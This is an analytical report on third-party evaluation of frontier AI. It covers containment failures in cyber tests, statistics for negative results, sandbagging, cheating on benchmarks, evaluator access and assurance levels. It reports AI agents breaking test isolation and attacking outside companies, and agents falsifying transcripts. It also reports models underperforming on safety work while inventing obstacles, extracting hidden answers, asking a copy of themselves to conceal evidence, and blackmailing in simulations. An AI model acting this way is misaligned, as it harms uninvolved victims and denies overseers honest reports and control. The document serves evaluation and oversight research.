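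The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. Evaluators rely on transcripts to establish what happened, so they have to prevent agents from accessing the recording system. METR later argued that companies should protect such monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. In return, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report apart from a general description of its scope and terms. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The larger limitation was the report's scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's handling of its own investigation and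 its planned remedies. The report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI can now run such tests safely.

Six days was also short by METR's own standard. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including into whether particular training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer, at eight weeks with an option to extend. It also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

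OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides some of the details missing from the outside investigation. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. Its security staff began investigating on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

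OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What evaluators now have to show

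Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed both internal and external ones by 31 August. By then it had also asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists these practices, which are the most detailed public statement so far of what a developer expects from an outside tester. Irregular went further, according to Semafor's source, and cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

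Anthropic's first condition is verified isolation. By default, the test environment can connect only to the model, and the evaluator has to check this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The attempt might expose the kind of unknown flaw that defeated OpenAI's isolation, though failure to escape would not prove that the environment is secure. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that people will struggle to build a secure enclosure for a system far more intelligent than they are.

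Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Some of AISI's agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to succeed within them, so impossible tasks don't fully explain why agents break limits. Checking for a solution also becomes harder as models improve, because testing the strongest models may require problems that no human has solved.

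Prompts have to state the limits of the exercise as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the factual statement is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

Evaluators also need to monitor runs live. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that this is hard because the model is supposed to be hacking, so ordinary security software flags most of its legitimate actions. The real-world attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to give the monitor a description of what the exercise permits, and to have it alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond that.

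A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review transcripts afterwards, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had built them after the incidents. Evaluators would be safer if they also tracked network connections, which do not depend on the model's account of its actions.

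An evaluator needs someone with the authority to stop a run at any hour, and a rule about who can approve a restart. AISI's one-hour response is a reasonable minimum standard for an evaluator to demonstrate in a drill. An automatic stop is preferable, because a one-hour response would have been too slow to protect the 15 systems that ran the package from Mythos 5.

The organisations differed in how quickly and fully they reported incidents. Anthropic identified its first three incidents by 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. AISI contained its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. Irregular's public account was criticised for not giving the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, "Nothing in the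 post is falsifiable by an outside reader." AISI's technical report named the models, counted the actions and gave times of detection, which makes it the better example for other evaluators.

Liability is the least settled of these matters. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer-misuse and data-protection law, and that the affected companies never consented to being targets. It found no public statement on whether regulators had been notified or whether any victim was considering legal action. Anthropic's published practices contain no deadline for telling victims and no rule about who pays for damage. An evaluator should settle both in its contract before the first run, and get insurance or the developer's promise to cover claims. Without either protection, a small nonprofit might not survive a lawsuit, even if the developer was partly to blame.

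### Who checks containment, and who can afford it

Developers and evaluators currently check themselves and each other. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that no independent regulator verifies that a test environment is safe, and that Anthropic itself decided when external testing could resume. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testers, including those on isolation, monitoring and when to stop a run. It also promised to bring together state institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices. Shared rules would help, but someone would still have to check that evaluators follow them.

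The inspector could be a state institute such as AISI or another evaluator such as METR. AISI has had an incident of its own and METR has disclosed the theft of an access key, but an inspector doesn't have to be infallible to find an open connection. Much of the work requires no access to developers' secrets, because an inspector can examine the network and use a publicly available model to try to get out of it. An inspector could also test the monitors, as a METR employee and a Redwood employee did when they spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

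Containing a model takes time and money, and small evaluators have little of either. Some testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before release. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, which leaves little time for the long escape tests that Anthropic recommends. Realistic closed environments are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, estimated that a single unpublished software flaw to use as a test target costs $50,000 to $100,000. One developer suggested that he instead let the model look for new flaws on the open internet, which would save money but shift the risk to people outside the test.

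The conditions could therefore leave dangerous cyber testing to a few large firms and state institutes, which would worsen the shortage of evaluators. Large firms can also fail to contain a model. Irregular left a connection open in 2026, though it had raised $80 million the year before. The victims were companies that had no part in the tests, and the incidents halted Anthropic's external cyber evaluations for weeks, including for evaluators who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's rules apply only to partners running cyber-related tests with their own systems, so an evaluator that gives a model written biology questions would not need the same precautions.

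For these reasons, the case for strict conditions is stronger than the case for exempting small evaluators from them. Several evaluators could share an environment that an outside inspector has already tested, so they would not each have to build their own. Developers could also give evaluators access earlier. If developers require weeks of preparation but provide a model only days before release, small evaluators will have to turn down the work or skip the checks.

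## Judging whether test results show that a model cannot do harm

A model may fail a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the ability, because the evaluator made too few attempts or gave it poor tools, or because it detected the test and performed below its ability. Statistics can show how much uncertainty a small number of attempts leaves, but poor tools and deliberate underperformance need separate checks. Without those checks, a failed test does not establish that the model lacks the ability.

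### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of completing a dangerous task in every run, and the runs are independent. The probability that it fails all n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failures, the usual estimate of how high p could still be is the 95% upper bound, the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n beyond a few dozen runs.

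| Runs, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | more than 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | more than 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A model that failed all ten of its runs on AISI's simulated company network could still have a true success rate of about one in four.

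The last column matters because attackers can retry. If 100 test runs all fail, the evaluator still can't rule out a 95% chance that a criminal who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance is at most 5%, the evaluator would need about 5,840 runs without a success. A full attempt on AISI's network costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, the runs would cost about $500,000 for a single task.

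The upper bound also applies only to the model version, tools and task that the evaluator tested. In the Palisade replication trial, GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 85 runs, which puts its upper bound at 3.5%. GPT-5.4, released about four months later, succeeded in 33% of its runs.

If 300 runs all share a fault, they are not 300 independent pieces of evidence. For example, if a broken tool makes the task impossible, every run will fail, however capable the model is. The evaluator can guard against this by having a person or another model complete the task in the same environment.

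The same arithmetic applies to tests of what a model tends to do. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that several later models had never done so in the original test. But it cautioned that prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the results, and that the results did not guarantee safety in other situations.

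A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models in new situations. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. The researchers warned against ranking models' general safety from only 20 runs per model in scenarios chosen to find failures. A model that behaved well in all 20 runs could still misbehave up to 14% of the time in the same scenario.

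### Weak elicitation

An evaluator can suspect weak elicitation when scores jump after someone improves the tools, or when scores are still rising as the computing budget runs out. AISI saw both in its cyber tests. Another sign is that a new model does worse than its predecessor for no obvious reason.

One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 measured whether the model could time harmful actions well enough to avoid detection. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic judged the model "under-elicited" enough to undermine confidence in the result, and had no other test to use instead. Another test gave the model a harmful side task to carry out unnoticed, and Opus 4.6 did worse than earlier models under some conditions. Anthropic was confident that the lower score was real, but Mowshowitz objects that it did not explain why. An outside evaluator should not accept a surprisingly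 low score without such an explanation.

Developers can help by sharing the set-up that works best for their own staff. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it a guide to running the model with OpenAI's Codex coding tools, and a "railfree" version of the model alongside the final one. Evaluators can also publish results at different budgets, so that readers can see whether performance had levelled off.

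Even a well-equipped nonprofit will have less computing power than the developer. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that AI companies can do much more with the same model because they can run it on vastly more computing power. If a model fails a dangerous task when run on an evaluator's computing budget, that is reasonable evidence that an ordinary criminal couldn't use it for that task, but weaker evidence that the developer's own agents couldn't do it.

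### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test may mention this in its written reasoning, or behave differently when the evaluator changes only a cue that it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

Some models behave worse when they are being tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which invited cheating. The model refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. An evaluator who tried only one of these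 settings would have misjudged how the model behaved in the other.

A sensible check is to run the same task with and without the cues that reveal it is a test, and report the difference. But removing every cue is often impossible, because the precautions that contain a model also make a test easier to recognise. A sealed network and a prompt that sets limits on the exercise both suggest that the situation is not real. For dangerous tests, evaluators will often have to accept that the model has recognised the test and try to estimate how much this changes the result.

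Evaluation awareness is a particular concern if the model uses it to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI recently found something similar in GPT-6 Astra, although it did not establish a motive. According to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps to safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself.

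OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when OpenAI described the task as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities work. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, wrote that the team had no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that Astra treated the tasks as questionable but avoided refusing them openly.

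The lower score matters more to an evaluator than the motive behind it. If a model underperforms on questions about viruses or hacking, as Astra did on safety research, a dangerous-capability test will understate what it can do.

The finding also casts doubt on the common practice of reading a model's written reasoning to detect sandbagging. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Anthropic checked a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to hold back without ever mentioning it.

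In most of the Astra sessions, however, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. The reasoning sometimes included a brief ethical doubt, so it is still worth reading for signs of underperformance, but a lack of such signs is no longer strong evidence that the model made a full effort.

A better check is a matched task, a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one. The evaluator sees whether the model scores much higher on it. Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task can also reveal hidden ability, because the training rewards successes the model might otherwise withhold, but this is more demanding and requires the developer's cooperation.

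### Tests that are too easy, and later changes

An easy test is reassuring only while models fail it, because a model that can't manage a simple step is unlikely to complete a difficult attack. Once models pass, the test no longer supports a claim that they cannot do harm, though passing doesn't show that they can.

Anthropic tests its models for automated research and development (R&D), meaning AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for this have saturated, which means that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

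Measurements become unreliable even before a model finds every task too easy. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the upper end of the estimate was more than 20 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR attributed this to noise from limited test data. An evaluator with such results can still say that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but needs harder tasks to set an upper limit.

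Harder tasks do not help if the developer later changes the model. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 on the condition that OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or its "affordances", roughly the tools and access available to it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a claim with similar limits. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, and extended the argument only to future models within a stated scope.

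Outsiders often cannot tell when such a limit has passed. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered the period to 15 July. By October the company had finished training two more unreleased models, known publicly only as Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An evaluator therefore needs the developer to promise to report relevant changes, and should set an expiry date in case the developer doesn't report them.

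### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how one scoring decision can determine a result. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

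| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure is fair if the question is whether the model did the assigned work. But it can understate capability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. When deciding whether a model is too weak to be dangerous, underestimating its capability is worse than overestimating it.

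Counting cheating as success has the opposite fault, because stealing an answer to a programming problem does not show that the model can write the program. It does show some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses, which an evaluator of hacking ability would want to know about, but METR had not designed the tasks to measure that skill. The resulting figure of more than 270 hours was also well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

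Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. If the model cheated mainly on tasks it found hard, the remaining tasks would also be a biased sample. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so better instructions might produce cleaner data. An evaluator could also fix the bugs that the model exploited and rerun those tasks, if it had time.

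METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

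This was probably the best judgement available, but weaker than a direct measurement. OpenAI supplied the scores for its own model and had the right to approve what METR published. Relying on a trend is also likely to miss a model that departs from it, which is the kind an evaluator would most want to catch.

METR mainly evaluated Sol's capabilities, but it also considered the model's tendencies, using its own observations and incidents that OpenAI had disclosed. Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and in one type of incident it tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR found it reassuring that this behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably also detect more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

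Events soon weakened that argument. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during tests in which the company was not monitoring their written reasoning. Astra later began to underperform often without saying so, which Sol had not done, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. METR had warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. It added that evaluators cannot determine whether this has happened from an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

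### When the model can do the dangerous thing

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as critical, so an evaluator can no longer conclude that a model like this is unable to do harm. The evaluator has to judge whether the safeguards would stop someone from using this ability, and whether the model might use it without being asked.

The upper-bound formula is less helpful for testing safeguards. If a filter blocks all 300 randomly chosen harmful requests, the evaluator can put its failure rate for similar requests below 1%. But attackers don't choose requests at random. They look for a method that works, then reuse and share it. A useful test therefore needs skilled people with enough time to adapt to the defences, and the evaluator should report how long they tried.

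A filter that works in a test may also be missing from some of the developer's traffic. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on traffic from some of Anthropic's contractors until April 2026. Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months, and an evaluator who tested only the public product would have missed this too. Finding such a gap requires tracing every route by which people and programs reach the model and checking which safeguards operate on each.

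A developer's internal safeguards need the same attention, because its own agents may have fewer restrictions than the public product. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such an exercise helps the developer fix vulnerabilities but cannot show that none remain.

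In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes a wider assessment. Evaluators would examine a developer's internal incidents and consider whether training might have suppressed evidence of worse tendencies. They would also judge whether internal agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. METR had already tried part of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside those companies would start operating without authorisation.

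Evidence about a model's tendencies has some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. But a model with only short-term aims can still do damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An evaluator also has to consider what would happen if someone stole the weights, since a thief could run the model without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers.

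A claim about safeguards is harder to support than a claim that a model lacks an ability, because it depends on the model, the company's systems and staff, and the attackers. Any of these can change after the assessment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports make this broader kind of argument, and METR's reviews are the best public record of how outside reviewers have judged it. METR has usually agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the argument for it too weak.

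In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its intentions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests of the model's tendencies, which it thought might be less reliable because the model could have recognised that it was being tested. Those tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that more might remain undetected.

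METR (2026) used its own time-horizon measurement and early results from unreleased tests as well as Anthropic's evidence. But it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator who has to decide before release does not have evidence from public use.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such matters poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating it completely.

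METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the claim because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. Some of this evidence also existed only because Anthropic had released the model months earlier.

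In reviewing the February report, METR both checked whether the developer's argument held up and judged the risk, and it reported the two findings separately. A certifying body would be wise to do the same. An outside body that checked only the argument would have had to reject the report, while one that judged only the risk might have approved it without mentioning the defective survey.

By its August report, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In a heading, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

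METR's findings in November were less favorable to Anthropic. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point and invited METR to investigate.

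METR spent about eleven weeks on the work, with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also reviewed the August report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

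The estimate is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and benchmark scores alone gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives reasons the figure could be too high or too low. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

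METR treated its sources with some care, giving very little weight to informal polls that pointed towards its own conclusion. In those polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Readers can't check the rest of METR's reasoning as closely, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its threshold, based on her reading of the report and the company's policy. But with a range from 1.3 to 3, an evaluator could not confidently certify that Anthropic was above or below a threshold of 2. Whoever sets such a threshold has to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the purpose is to have safeguards ready in time, the developer should have to show that it is still below the threshold.

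### Whether a certificate would mislead

One could argue that nobody should issue certificates when the evidence is this uncertain. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She expects results to become less accurate as systems grow more complex. A buyer or minister might also see an official certificate and not read its conditions. In 2023, the public came to believe that METR's predecessor had audited GPT-4, though it had issued no certificate. In 2026, METR was still warning people not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust oversight.

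The critics are right to object to any certificate that calls a model "safe" or reduces the findings to a pass, because none of the evidence discussed here would support such a certificate.

Refusing to issue any statement also has a drawback. Buyers and governments still have to make decisions, and they would depend more on the developer's account, which can contain errors. In its reviews, METR found a miscounted survey answer in one of Anthropic's reports and an understated rate of progress in another. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, though it's hard to say whether they are sufficient.

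An evaluator can avoid much of the danger by certifying only what it observed. It could write that, between two dates, it made 300 attempts to get a named version of a model to copy itself to an undefended server. It would list the tools, the computing budget and any stages it had supplied. If every attempt failed, it could report 95% confidence that the success rate under those conditions was below 1%. It would also describe its checks for weak elicitation and underperformance. The finding would expire after three months, or sooner if the developer trained the model further or gave it new tools.

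An insurer could use such a statement to set the terms of a policy for those three months, and another evaluator could try to prove it wrong. But it would be of little use to a government that wanted to know whether the model could survive on the internet against determined opposition. The evaluator should state this limit on the first page, because a reader who needs that answer may not read as far as the conditions.

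Someone also has to watch for events that would invalidate the certificate. Anthropic overlooked the gap in its own biological filters, so a developer's promise to report changes is not enough. The evaluator needs the right to check while the certificate is in force and to withdraw it publicly.

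## Getting sufficient access to the model and the developer

Evaluators can run many tests with an ordinary customer account, but they need the developer's help for most of the checks that make a negative result believable. They need a version of the model they can fine-tune to reveal hidden abilities, and they need to see the developer's own systems to find gaps in the safeguards. Developers decide how much of this access to provide.

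### What each kind of access is for

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. It classifies access by depth. An evaluator with no access before release can test only the commercial product. The product's filters may hide some of the model's abilities, and the evaluator may discover a dangerous one after people have begun to use the product. With "black-box" access, the evaluator can send the model requests before release and read its output. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations or the ability to fine-tune it. "White-box" access gives full access to those calculations.

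Black-box access is more useful if the developer provides special versions of the model. A "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, keeps the evaluator from mistaking a refusal for inability, as does switching off the filters. The model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before answering, also helps to distinguish a refusal from a real failure, though in OpenAI's tests of Astra the reasoning often gave no sign of underperformance. Even then, an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

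Fine-tuning shows what someone could get from the model after training it for a harmful purpose, so the evaluator is less likely to underestimate the worst case. It matters most for models that customers can download or fine-tune themselves.

Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model would answer a dangerous question correctly 2% of the time. An evaluator who asked ten times would have an 82% chance of never seeing the correct answer, but the log-probabilities could reveal it directly. This works best for short answers and helps little with a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps.

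With white-box access, an evaluator can look inside the model for signs of lying or of abilities it does not display, and can alter its internal state to bring out those abilities. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator do this through a controlled interface. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that researchers had shown the value of such methods on open models, but that no external evaluator had tried them on a closed one.

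Information about the model prevents other errors. If evaluators know which dangerous subjects remained in the training data, they can test for what the model probably learned. Seeing the developer's instructions to the model and the list of tools the model can use lets them check whether they are testing something close to the real product. Full records of the developer's own tests make it harder for the company to report only the favourable runs, or only results obtained with the safeguards on.

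Evaluators also need evidence about the company. Incident logs can reveal misbehaviour that tests missed, and interviews show whether staff follow the written rules. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that documents describe a system's intended design, which limits what a reviewer can learn from them about how it performs in practice.

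*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from METR's three weeks of attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR found a flaw that could leave some of the company's agents largely unmonitored, and described it as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in also had to ask OpenAI's staff how the company had assembled its data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved too limited.

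Time and computing power limit how much evaluators can do with the rest of their access. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Yet Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with too little computing power may conclude that a model cannot do a task when it only ran out of computing budget.

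### Whether one kind of access can replace another

Charnock and colleagues think log-probabilities or richer information can partly make up for a short test, because the evaluator learns more from each run. But they do not think one kind of access can fully replace another. An evaluator with the complete training data and months to work could still miss a backdoor that white-box methods would find easily.

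In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit other models. They varied how deeply each probe could access the model, how many queries it could make and how large the probe was, and measured how well it audited.

The best combination depended on the task. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for a different one, deeper access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, initial access to the model's internal layers mattered most. More access did not always help the probes recognise kinds of lies absent from their training data, but larger probes still did better.

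These results apply only loosely to tests for serious harm. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had built, and the third used four language models with at most 72 billion parameters. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, at most 200,000 parameters, not the budget for running an agent through a long cyberattack. But the manipulation result is relevant to anyone who wants to certify a developer's claims. If an evaluator doubts that the developer's evidence is genuine, more queries may not make up for a refusal to show the model's internals.

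Charnock and colleagues group the kinds of access into three Access Levels. At Access Level 1, the evaluator gets black-box access with raw reasoning, a helpful-only version and filters that it can switch off. It also gets basic information about training, a fuller account of the safeguards, and at least 20 business days to do the evaluation. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests. Access Level 3 adds white-box access, the developer's full test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data and more than 20 days.

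They suggest Level 1 for minor updates, Level 2 for models significantly more capable than their predecessors, and Level 3 for very large jumps in capability, particularly if the release decision depends on the external evaluation's results. They consider Level 2 clearly achievable for developers. A developer that allows only a week of testing does not meet even Level 1, however good its other terms are.

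### The AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with good access can still reach an unreliable conclusion by lacking time or independence, or by looking in the wrong place. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues cover these problems as well as access. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and the last two assume that large investments in research begin soon.

| Assurance level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible |
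|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, raw reasoning, some inside information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2 (moderate) | Months; grey-box access, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting; policies that staff do not follow | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
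| 3 (high) | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

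A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor could say that it had reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using.

Level 1 is too limited to count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Brundage and colleagues still recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI because evaluators can do it now and it provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, where an error would do more damage. For example, that group could include any company that had produced, within the past year, a system less than three months behind the best.

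Cost is another reason not to demand the highest level everywhere. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

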